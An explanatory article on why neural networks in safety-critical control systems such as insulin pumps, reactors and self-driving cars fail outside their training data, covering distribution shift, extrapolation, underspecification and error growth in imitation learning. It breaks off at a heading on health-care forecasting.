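# Why deep neural networks in safety-critical cyber-physical systems generalise poorly and make implausible predictions, and how such failures are detected

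## Neural networks inside physical control systems, and the two ways they fail

A cyber-physical system is one in which software reads sensors and acts on a physical process. Examples include an insulin pump that adjusts its own dose, a chemical plant under computer control, and a car that steers itself. Many of these systems now contain deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions built in layers, with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers collect recorded examples and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the outputs closely match the examples, rather than writing the network's rules by hand.

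Networks built this way have two weaknesses that matter for safety. They can generalise poorly, making large errors on inputs unlike their training examples. They can also make implausible predictions, which contradict an established fact about the domain, such as a law of physics, the effect of insulin on the body or the layout of a road. Both failures can occur without a broken part or an attacker, even in a network with high average accuracy. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) surveys research on such shortcomings and concludes that cyber-physical systems containing deep networks are "likely to suffer from safety concerns".

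### Once round the loop

Automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes is one example of a neural network inside a physical control system. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a network uses recent readings to estimate where glucose is heading. A controller, the part that turns estimates into commands, calculates a dose. The pump delivers the insulin and is the system's actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. The insulin lowers the person's glucose over the next few hours, and the sensor measures the result. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's actions change what it measures next, so an error at one point can affect later inputs.

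A loop like this can work without a neural network. *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements* describes a trial in critically ill patients in which the loop consisted of a glucose sensor, two syringe pumps and a laptop running a conventional control algorithm. When engineers do add a network, they usually use it for perception, forecasting or choosing actions.

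Perception turns raw sensor data into an estimate of the current state. In the driving system of *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), networks estimate the car's distance from the centre of its lane and from the vehicle ahead. Rain and fog can make these estimates worse. The rest of the system is classical control engineering, which has well-developed methods of analysis, so much of the difficulty in arguing that the car is safe comes from the networks.

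A forecasting network predicts the future value of a physical quantity. *PMB-NN* (Zhang, Que and Wang, 2026) compares several networks that predict the glucose level 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead from three hours of glucose readings, insulin doses and meals.

A network can also choose the action itself. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of trials, reports a pilot study in which six adults with type 1 diabetes used a system called AIDANET for a week. In this system, an 11-kilobyte network replaces the usual control algorithm and issues the small insulin doses. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its doses were within 0.0317 units of those the original algorithm would have given.

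Some networks do more than one of these jobs. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested one that detects meals the wearer has not announced and delivers a recommended insulin dose. It missed about one in six meals, and about one in six of its detections was false. In such a system, a perception error can lead directly to a dose the person did not need.

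The network's job also affects how easily anyone can find a mistake afterwards. Engineers can compare a 30-minute glucose forecast with the actual glucose level half an hour later, but they can't check a dose this way because nobody observes what a different dose would have done.

### What training minimises, and what a test score covers

Suppose engineers have *n* examples, each with an input *x* and a correct output *y*. They choose a loss function ℓ, which measures how far the network's output *f*(*x*) lies from *y*, and adjust the parameters to make the average loss small:

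$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Developers want to minimise the network's average error over every situation the system will ever meet. They cannot compute that, so they minimise the average error over a sample instead. The training distribution is the range and relative frequency of the situations from which the sample is drawn.

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that this average fits badly with how safety engineers think. Safety engineers typically calculate risk as exposure (how often a situation arises) times severity (how bad the outcome would be). The average reflects frequency, since common situations supply more examples, but it reflects severity only if someone weights the loss or adds extra examples of the dangerous cases. A standard classification loss gives the same penalty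 for labelling a person as road as for labelling a bus as a truck. Rare situations also have little effect on the average. If a network fails every time in a situation that makes up one example in a thousand, its accuracy drops by a tenth of a percentage point.

Engineers estimate how the network will do on new data by measuring its error on examples held back from training. This test error is a fair estimate only if the test examples and the future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. The condition is easy to break. For example, if engineers randomly split the frames of one video sequence between the training and test sets, almost identical images land in both, and the test error becomes unreliable. Abrecht and colleagues call this leakage and warn that recordings from the same few neighbourhoods of a city can cause it too.

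Even a properly measured test score is an average over data collected in a particular way, so it only supports claims about more data collected that way. It doesn't show how the network will perform in another city, on another patient or in the same plant after a refit. Houben and colleagues note that real applications often violate the same-distribution assumption and that performance then usually gets worse. The next section explains why a fitted function makes errors outside its data.

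### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use, so that the joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*) of inputs and outcomes changes. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of shift, according to which part of the distribution changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and outcome, *P*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. For example, mounting the camera at a new angle alters every image the network receives, but not what counts as a pedestrian. Weather has a similar effect, although heavy rain may also hide things that no network could recover from the image.

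In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the frequencies of the outcomes change while each outcome looks the same as before. For example, street recordings usually contain far fewer wheelchair users than people walking, and a detector may recognise wheelchair users less well. If it does, its overall error rate will rise when the car drives near a rehabilitation clinic, where wheelchairs are common. The detector still recognises wheelchair users as well as it did before, but they make up more of the people it has to detect.

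The relation itself can also change, so that the same input leads to a different outcome. This is called concept shift. In *Staying Alive*, Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues (2025) simulated a patient with type 2 diabetes whose insulin sensitivity fell from 0.5 to 0.3, in their model's units, over a year. By the end, the same dose lowered glucose less, and a network fitted to the earlier data had no input that would reveal the difference. They say so large a fall is unlikely in practice, but they chose it to stress their updating method. They also simulated a chemical reactor in which one reaction rate slowly increased, so that the same feed gave different concentrations.

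Their explanation of why networks miss such drift seems to apply well beyond these simulations. The training records may cover too short a period to show a slow change, measurement noise may hide it, and operators often do not measure the changing quantity at all. Concept shift is hard to detect by monitoring the inputs, since each input can look ordinary. In a closed loop, though, the inputs may shift too, because a patient who responds less to insulin will tend to run higher glucose.

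### Wrong outputs and impossible outputs

Suppose a person's glucose is 180 mg/dL and a network forecasts that it will be 150 in half an hour, but it turns out to be 170. The forecast was wrong by 20 mg/dL but plausible, because glucose can fall from 180 to 150 in that time. Now suppose someone adds two units of insulin to the network's input, changes nothing else, and the forecast rises. The new forecast is implausible because it contradicts the known effect of insulin, and this is clear without waiting half an hour for the true value.

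Showing that an output is wrong requires the true value, whereas showing that it is implausible requires only a constraint that the truth must satisfy. The constraint may apply to a single output, such as the height of a detected pedestrian, or to several outputs together. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of a network that places object A on top of B, B on top of C, and C on top of A. Each claim could be true on its own, but at least one must be false. The constraint may also apply to how the output responds when an input changes, as in the insulin example.

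Most wrong outputs break no constraint, so a plausibility check will not catch them. Implausible outputs are also not simply the result of unfamiliar inputs. Four cases show how independent the two failures are.

Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a stop sign whose design was absent from the training data. The network may still classify it correctly, because novelty makes an error more likely but not certain. Lin (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, likewise notes that an out-of-distribution input, meaning one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce, does not necessarily make the whole system unsafe.

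The network may also fail to generalise and miss the new sign, in which case the car may not stop. But many intersections have no stop sign, so the output is plausible, and checking it against the laws of physics would not reveal the mistake.

The glucose forecasters of Zhang and colleagues are a good example of networks that give impossible outputs for familiar inputs. The team trained them on earlier records from 25 people and tested them on the last fifth of the same people's records. When records of background insulin were available, a gated recurrent unit (a common design for time series) had the lowest median error at 30 minutes, 15.81 mg/dL. The team then took test windows with high glucose, added a two-unit insulin dose to the input and checked whether the forecast fell or at least stayed level. Pooled over all their settings, the median share of windows in which it did so was 0.11.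 In the rest, more insulin produced a higher forecast. The edited windows are not real records, and a dose added by hand may itself be a little unusual, but the problem was still one that the error score had not revealed.

The last case is traffic prediction. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined a network called HPTR on the validation portion of Argoverse 2, a collection of recorded traffic scenes. Of the trajectories it predicted, 89.1% contained at least one step that broke the limits on acceleration or on the sharpness of a turn. Only 15.6% of all steps did so, which means that a typical infeasible trajectory was reasonable except for a few steps. The recorded trajectories also contain infeasible steps, and *TPK* (2025) suggests that the network probably learns to reproduce them, along with sensor noise. If that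 is right, HPTR generalised rather well, because it closely matched data that were physically impossible in places.

Other impossible motions are much easier to spot. When *Imagining The Road Ahead* (2021) let a network move simulated cars from one moment to the next without a model of how a vehicle steers, some of the cars drove sideways or spun.

A network can also make mistakes on familiar inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) observes that a trained network often misclassifies some of its training examples. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore insist on separating the question of whether an input is unlike the training data from the question of whether the output is incorrect.

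### How the automotive safety literature sorts the failures

Car makers and their suppliers have named many of these problems. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), a paper from Valeo and Volkswagen on highly automated driving, lists five "insufficiencies" of deep networks. Three of them concern the network's inputs and outputs.

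| Insufficiency | Where it shows | Examples from Sämann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of generalisation | Inputs whose distribution differs from the training data | European training scenes, Asian streets; a different camera lens |
| Lack of robustness | Disturbances in the input | Dust, raindrops or smashed insects on the sensor; lost data packets |
| Lack of plausibility | The output | Pedestrians at positions that physical laws exclude; impossible sizes and shapes |

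The other two are lack of explainability, since nobody can fully trace which features led to an output, and lack of efficiency, which covers computing time and memory. Sämann and colleagues also count misplaced confidence as a plausibility problem, because a network can assign high confidence to a false prediction. This stretches the term, since an overconfident output may describe a physically possible scene, unlike a prediction of a pedestrian floating above the road.

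The distinction between generalisation and robustness is not very clear either. The list includes wet weather as a change in the distribution and raindrops on the lens as a disturbance, but both make the input unlike the training data, and both can occur in the same shower. Plausibility is easier to separate from the other two, because its entry describes the output without specifying what kind of input led to it.

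Abrecht and colleagues, at Bosch, sort failures by cause instead. Their fourteen "safety concerns" include poor coverage of the open world, mislabelled data, brittleness under small input changes, and test metrics that ignore safety. Implausibility is not one of them, so an impossible pedestrian would be a symptom, and the engineer would have to find which of the fourteen concerns caused it. This arrangement seems more useful for repairing a network than for catching a bad output while the car is moving, when only the symptom is available.

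Both groups describe a chain of steps by which a weakness becomes dangerous. Abrecht and colleagues take their terms from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard about hazards that arise although no component is faulty. The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that this can be a limit on technical performance or a gap in the specification. The insufficiency may go unnoticed for years until a particular circumstance, called a triggering condition, activates it. The network then produces a bad output, which may lead the vehicle to behave hazardously.

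In the stop-sign example, the network is weak because its training data held no similar signs. The trigger is the car's arrival at such a sign, the bad output is the failure to recognise it, and the hazardous behaviour is driving on. A bad output can still lead to safe behaviour. If the network mistakes the new sign for another that also requires stopping, the car stops anyway. Sämann and colleagues make the same distinction more plainly, calling a measurable malfunction of the network an error and a malfunction of the whole system, such as braking for no reason, a failure. In their terms, not every error becomes a failure.

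Different chains of causes can also lead to the same output. A network may miss a stop sign because the sign's design is new to it, or because an attacker has placed a misleading pattern in the scene, and the two call for different remedies. Abrecht and colleagues therefore think it inadequate to treat bad outputs without looking for their causes.

Their analysis covers only perception tasks without a feedback loop, where the chain runs in one direction. In a closed loop, the end of the chain can affect its start. If a bad forecast leads to too large a dose of insulin, glucose may fall to a level that is rare in the training records, and the network has to make its next forecast from that level.

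## Why a network fitted to limited data fails outside it

A network's output for an input unlike its training examples depends on its design, randomness in training and which examples engineers collected. Errors on such inputs have four main causes. The training data may lack the situation. The network may extend a trend past the point where the real process follows it. Several rules may fit the data equally well, and training may produce the wrong one. In a closed loop, the network's own actions may lead to states that nobody recorded.

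### Situations missing from the data

Suppose that a situation makes up a fraction *p* of everything a system meets, and that engineers collect *n* examples independently of one another. Each example has a probability of 1 − *p* of showing something else, so the probability that the whole dataset lacks the situation is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If a situation occurs once in 10,000 examples, a dataset of 20,000 will contain two examples of it on average, but has about a 13.5% chance of containing none. Engineers would need about 46,000 examples to reduce that chance to 1%, and even then they would typically have only four or five examples of the situation to train on.

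A single rare situation may not matter much, but there can be many of them. If 1,000 situations each have a frequency of one in 10,000, a dataset of 20,000 examples will lack about 135 of them on average. Together, those 135 make up more than 1% of everything the system encounters.

The calculation assumes that the examples are independent, but examples recorded from physical systems rarely are. Suppose the 20,000 examples are video frames from 100 drives, and the situation is a type of weather that lasts for a whole drive and occurs on one drive in 10,000. Because all frames from a drive show the same weather, the probability of missing it depends on the number of drives, and rises from 13.5% to 99%.

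More data won't help a network handle a situation that the collection method excludes. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this sample selection bias. In their example, the makers of a handwriting dataset throw out illegible characters, so the dataset has too few of the characters that people tend to write unclearly. An engineer who deletes start-ups and faults from a plant's records because they look abnormal creates the same kind of gap. Conditions can also change after the data is collected. Tamang and colleagues mention models that predict electricity demand from past usage times, temperature and humidity. These models fail when the climate changes or people adopt renewable energy.

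### A limit on the error in a new domain

There is a well-known upper limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from one set of conditions to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived it for classifiers that choose between two labels. They call the conditions that supplied the training data the source domain, and the conditions of use the target domain. Let *H* be the set of classifiers that training could produce. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *h* in *H* satisfies

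$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

The left-hand side is the error rate in the target domain, which developers want to know. The terms on the right have the following meanings.

| Term | Meaning | What engineers need to work it out |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_S(h)$ | Error rate in the source domain | Labelled source examples |
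| $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ | Half the estimated divergence, a measure of how much the inputs of the two domains differ | Unlabelled inputs from both domains |
| The square root, times 4 | Allowance for estimating the divergence from only *m′* inputs per domain; *d*, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the classifiers in *H* are | The values of *m′*, *d* and δ |
| λ | Sum of the source and target errors of the classifier in *H* for which that sum is smallest | Labelled examples from both domains |

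Half the divergence is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in *H*, between how often a pair disagrees on source inputs and how often it disagrees on target inputs. If the gap is large, two classifiers can be almost indistinguishable on the source data and still give different answers in the target domain, where they can't both be right. Engineers can estimate a divergence of this kind by training another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it does, the larger the divergence.

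The term λ covers concept shift, where the correct label for the same input differs between domains. Suppose the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, but the correct label differs for 30% of them. The divergence is then zero, but every classifier must be wrong about those inputs in one domain or the other, so λ is at least 0.3.

Before a system enters a new domain, its developers can measure only the source error. They can estimate the divergence once they have inputs from the new domain, for example by driving a car with a recording camera through the new city. Estimating λ requires labelled examples from the new domain, and developers usually want a bound because they have too few of these. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when λ is large, no classifier in *H* does well in both domains, so training on source data alone is unlikely to work.

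The bound is also very loose for deep networks. With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled inputs from each domain, the square-root term alone is more than 20, although no error rate can exceed 1. Engineers therefore cannot use the bound to certify a perception network. It is still useful for identifying what has to go right when a network is used in a new domain, and it shows that a low test error meets only one of those requirements.

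### Straight lines beyond the data

The bound uses no information about the classifier's internal structure. For one very common kind of network, we can describe more specifically what happens outside the training data.

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output changes linearly with its input. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries and is linear within each one. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that an input moving outwards from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters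 a region it never leaves. From there on, the output changes at a constant rate.

This matters because the last region often begins close to the data, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. They trained ReLU networks on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The coefficient of determination, which equals 1 for a perfect straight line, was always above 0.99. They also proved that, for a very wide two-layer network under idealised training, the slope approaches a constant as the distance from the origin grows. Experiments with other depths, widths and training settings showed the same pattern.

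Consider an invented example. A pump pushes water through a valve, and engineers have records for valve openings of up to 60%. At 60%, the flow is 90% of the pump's capacity and is rising by 1.5 percentage points for each further point of opening. The real flow has to level off soon, since the pump can't deliver more than its capacity. If the network continues in a straight line, its prediction for a fully open valve is

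$$90 + 1.5 \times (100 - 60) = 150$$

or 150% of capacity, which is impossible. The prediction passes 100% when the valve is about 67% open. Between 60% and 67% the predictions are probably too high already, but they are physically possible, so a check against the pump's capacity would miss them. A random test set from the same records would contain no openings above 60% and would miss the whole problem.

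In tests by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks extrapolated well when the true function was linear and the training data surrounded the origin in every direction. They extrapolated poorly when the function was quadratic, a sum of cosines or a sum of square roots. They also failed on linear functions if the examples covered only some directions, for instance because one input never changed. This restriction matters for industrial data, where operators may hold a setting constant for years.

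*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) notes that networks trained on arithmetic often do well within their training range and much worse outside it, even when the task is only to add up the inputs or to copy one. Both tasks are linear, but the theorem on linear functions assumes a very wide network, plenty of data and examples in all directions. Ordinary training sets often fail to meet the conditions on data, which may explain the poor results.

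Replacing the ReLU with another unit mostly changes the shape of the error rather than removing it. Xu and colleagues also tried networks of tanh units, which level off at both ends. These extrapolated well only when the true function was a tanh and the data covered a wide enough range. Quadratic units worked for a quadratic function in a two-layer network but failed in a four-layer one, because stacking them produces higher powers. A unit that levels off might suit the valve, but only an engineer who already knows about the pump's capacity would have a reason to choose it.

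### High confidence far from the data

Classification networks usually report a confidence with each answer, and one might hope that it would drop when the input is strange. In a ReLU network it can do the opposite. The network first computes a score $f_k$ for each class *k*, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

$$\text{confidence in class } k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

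Far from the training data, each class score changes at a constant rate as the input moves further in a fixed direction. Unless two classes have scores that change at the same rate, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, and the softmax depends only on these gaps. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Hein and colleagues prove that the confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction, under a mild condition that rules out identical rates. Developers sometimes divide all scores by a constant to make a network less confident, but this only delays the effect because the gaps still grow without limit.

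The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not apply directly to images, since pixel brightness has a maximum. Many other sensors also have a fixed range. For such inputs, the confidence need not become extreme, but it is not guaranteed to fall either.

This overconfidence comes from the network's design. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with an older type, the radial basis function network, whose units respond strongly only to inputs close to stored training examples. For an input far from every stored example, all the units output nearly zero, so the class scores are almost equal and the network spreads its confidence evenly over the classes.

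### Several rules that fit the same data

Networks can also fail much closer to their training data, because more than one rule may fit the same dataset. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. When a clinic uses the network to help make the diagnosis, doctors have not yet marked the lesion.

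A larger dataset from the same doctors would not fix this network. The ink marks reflect the doctors' judgement, which may draw on information that is not in the image, so a network that uses the marks scores better on test images from the same source.

A related problem is confounding, in which a factor (the confounder) affects both an input and the outcome, so that the two move together whatever effect the input has. Suppose each unit of heat load on a reactor raises its temperature by one degree, each unit of cooling lowers it by one degree, and the operators always apply half a unit of cooling per unit of load. When the load is 10, they apply 5 units of cooling and the temperature rises by 5 degrees. When the load is 20, they apply 10 units and it rises by 10 degrees. If the records leave out the load, the rule that fits them perfectly is that each unit of cooling *raises* the temperature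 by one degree, which is the right size of effect but the wrong sign. The same problem arises in glucose forecasting, because people take insulin when they are about to eat.

Now suppose the records include the load. This removes the confounding, but at least three rules still fit every record exactly.

| Rule for the temperature rise | Load 20, cooling 10 (as recorded) | Load 20, cooling 16 (new) |
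|---|---|---|
| Load minus cooling (true) | 10 | 4 |
| Half the load | 10 | 10 |
| Equal to the cooling | 10 | 16 |

Held-out records from the same plant can't distinguish between these rules, because the same operators produced those records with the same habit. The rules give different predictions only when someone changes the cooling without changing the load, as a new controller would.

D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. They define a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many different predictors that score about the same on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases like the surgical ink, where the bad rule scores better in training. In an underspecified problem, the good rule scores just as well as the bad ones, and arbitrary details of the training run determine which one it produces.

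Their simplest illustration is an epidemic model with only two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so early data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 with five infectious days fits as well as a transmission rate of 0.4 with ten. Some pairs that fit the early data equally well predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and the pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting value of *D*. The equations in this example are exactly right, so a correct model form alone does not prevent the problem.

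D'Amour and colleagues looked for the effect in deep networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same images. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated ones. The team also tested the copies on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Two copies classified 51% of these differently, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same classes.

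This explanation has limits. Pixelation reduced the 50 networks' accuracy by about 56 points on average, while the choice of seed changed the result by only a few points. Most of the loss was therefore common to all the networks, and choosing the best seed would have recovered little of it. However, as D'Amour and colleagues stress, changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of equally good networks, so the true range of results may be wider.

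In a medical test closer to clinical conditions, the team trained ten networks to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point of the final stage of training. The networks' performance varied more on 287 images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The team also measured how well each network's confidence agreed with the actual frequency of disease. Two networks were nearly equal on this measure for all four familiar camera types but differed clearly on the fifth, so a hospital that compared them only on the familiar types would have had no reason to prefer either.

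Linear models can also have this problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Each model used different members of groups of closely related variants. All did about equally well on British test subjects, but their ranking on this group barely predicted their ranking on people from other backgrounds, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

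A test score measures performance on only one distribution, so networks with equal scores can behave differently on other data. To find out which rule a network has learned, engineers must test it on data for which the candidate rules give different answers. This means asking the reactor's operators to vary the cooling deliberately, within safe limits, or photographing some of the clinic's patients with the new camera before relying on the network.

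### How small mistakes grow in a closed loop

A controller can also create unfamiliar inputs through its own actions. Engineers often train controllers by imitation learning, in which they record an expert's actions and fit a network to reproduce them. Recordings of a good driver mostly show the car near the centre of its lane. If the network steers slightly wrong, it moves the car to a position that the expert rarely occupied. The recordings contain few examples of what to do there, so the network is more likely to steer wrong again.

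Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting penalty can grow with the square of the task's length. To see why, suppose a task has *T* steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the car is off the road. Suppose also that, in states the expert visits, the network's action differs from the expert's with probability ε at each step.

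Until the network makes its first mistake, it is in the same states as the expert would be. The probability that the first mistake comes at any particular step *t* is therefore at most ε. After the mistake, the system may be in a state that the expert never visited, where the training data guarantee nothing. In the worst case, the network then pays the full cost of 1 at step *t* and at every step that follows, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 steps in all. Adding this up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come gives an expected extra cost of at most

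$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; T^2\varepsilon$$

The limit of $T^2\varepsilon$ also holds if the error rate varies from step to step, as long as its average is ε.

Suppose a car makes ten decisions per second with an error rate of one in 100,000. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected extra cost over ten seconds would be 0.001. The worst-case limit is 0.1, a hundred times larger. Over twenty seconds, the cost of isolated mistakes doubles to 0.002, while the limit quadruples to 0.4.

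This limit describes the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do show quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the limit without further assumptions. But the derivation assumes that the network never recovers after a mistake, and real systems often can. For example, a car that drifts a few centimetres on a wide road can steer back.

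Ross and colleagues make this precise with a number *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is the error rate in the states that the *network* visits, the extra cost is at most

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

On the wide road, the expert needs only a few steps to recover, so *u* is small and the cost grows in proportion to *T*. On a mountain road without a barrier, one wrong action may add to the cost at every remaining step, so *u* can be as large as *T* and the cost again grows quadratically.

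The improved limit holds only if the network makes few errors in the states it reaches itself, and training on the expert's recordings alone can't ensure that. Ross and colleagues therefore propose DAgger (dataset aggregation). Engineers train a network on the expert's recordings and let it run. They record the states it reaches, ask the expert what the right action would have been in each, add these answers to the dataset and train again. After enough rounds, the data include the network's typical mistakes and their corrections. DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on two video games, a kart race and *Super Mario Bros.*

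Where recovery is possible, corrective data reduce the growth of error from quadratic to linear. These data are harder to collect from a patient or a chemical plant than from a video game, because collecting them requires letting a half-trained controller act. The expert must also judge on paper situations that they would normally have prevented.

### Steering angles and other continuous actions

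The quadratic limit depends on counting each action as right or wrong. This makes sense for the buttons of a game controller but not for a steering angle or an insulin dose. A network will almost never output exactly the expert's angle, so it counts as wrong nearly all the time, which makes the limit useless to an engineer. The size of the error in the angle matters, and so does whether the deviation shrinks or grows afterwards.

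Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error of an imitation-learning network in use can be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data. For example, if each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, the deviation is about 117 times its original size after 50 steps and nearly 14,000 times after 100.

This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially. The proof constructs two systems, each with its own expert. Both systems are stable with or without their own expert, but each expert would destabilise the other system. The recordings do not contain enough information to show which system is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would imitate either expert poorly. Any smooth, deterministic network that imitates the recordings well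 will destabilise one of the two systems, and small errors then multiply. In simulations of a system built this way, random actions and no action both started out worse than the trained networks but ended up better.

The result applies to every method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a smooth controller of this simple type. More elaborate controllers can escape it. If the system may be unstable, however, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method can rule out exponential growth in error using the expert's recordings alone. These are again worst cases built for the proof, and they do not show how often ordinary machines behave this way. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain imitation works, with limited growth in error, if the expert's data spread widely enough around the usual path.

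Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, draw two practical recommendations from this. One is action chunking, in which the network chooses several actions at once and carries them out without consulting the sensors in between. If the system is stable without corrections from the network, a deviation shrinks by itself during the chunk, whereas an imperfect network that reacts at every step may keep making it bigger. The guarantee holds only for systems with this stability. Many robot arms meet this condition because a simple built-in controller keeps them at the commanded position, but a car that points slightly out of its lane does not, since it will keep drifting until someone steers.

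For systems less tolerant of errors, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording some of the demonstrations. The noise pushes the system off its usual path in the same directions as the network's own errors later would, so the recordings show how the expert recovers. Unlike DAgger, this method does not require repeated rounds with the expert. In simulations of a running robot, it improved performance about as much as methods that use repeated rounds, and in a simulated humanoid it was more reliable than they were.

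The theory assumes that the controller knows the full state of the system and that the expert can correct small disturbances. The tests used simulated robots, where added noise can't hurt anyone. Anyone doing the same with a real car or a real patient would first need to show that the disturbances were small enough to be safe, and from small disturbances the network learns only about small deviations.

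### Controllers that search for the model's mistakes

Some controllers use a learned model to predict the results of many possible actions, then carry out the action with the best predicted result. This biases the choice towards actions whose results the model overestimates.

Let *J*(*u*) be the true benefit of an action *u*, and let the model's prediction be *J*(*u*) + *e*(*u*), where *e*(*u*) is the model's error. The controller picks the action $\hat u$ with the highest prediction, while the best action in reality is $u^*$. Since the prediction for $\hat u$ is at least as high as the one for $u^*$, it follows that

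$$e(\hat u) - e(u^*) \;\ge\; J(u^*) - J(\hat u) \;\ge\; 0$$

The model therefore overestimates the benefit of the chosen action by at least as much as that of the best action. The benefit the controller loses by not choosing the best action is at most the difference between these two errors.

A more thorough search can make the bias worse. Suppose all actions are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the controller will overestimate the benefit of its chosen action by about 1.5 if it compares 10 actions, 2.5 if it compares 100, and 3.2 if it compares 1,000. The model's average error across all actions is still zero, so a standard accuracy test would not reveal this overestimate.

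If a controller uses the fitted valve model to maximise water flow, it will open the valve fully, because the model predicts 150% of capacity there. This is also where the model is most wrong. If another part of the plant depends on the predicted flow for cooling, it will receive at most two-thirds of it. An engineer could keep the predictions reliable by forbidding openings above 60%, where the data end, but the plant would then give up any real flow between 90% and 100% of capacity.

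D'Amour and colleagues analysed a similar effect mathematically. They took simplified networks with the same error on the training distribution and looked for a small shift of the inputs that would harm one of them as much as possible. The shift they found roughly tripled that network's error but barely affected an independently generated one. This is only partly comparable to a controller, which searches for good outcomes and finds errors by accident, whereas they chose the shift to cause errors. In both cases, though, the inputs chosen depend on one network's mistakes, so its average error on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to its error on the chosen ones. The result also suggests that a second network will often not share the mistake, which is a reason to compare several networks before acting.

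Operating the plant corrects some of these errors. Once the valve is fully open, the flow meter shows at most 100% of capacity, and engineers can add the reading to the data and refit the model. But this correction comes only after the controller has taken the bad action. Errors can last much longer when the model underrates a good action, because the controller never tries it and the plant never produces the data that would correct the model.

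## Health care: glucose forecasts and clinical prediction models

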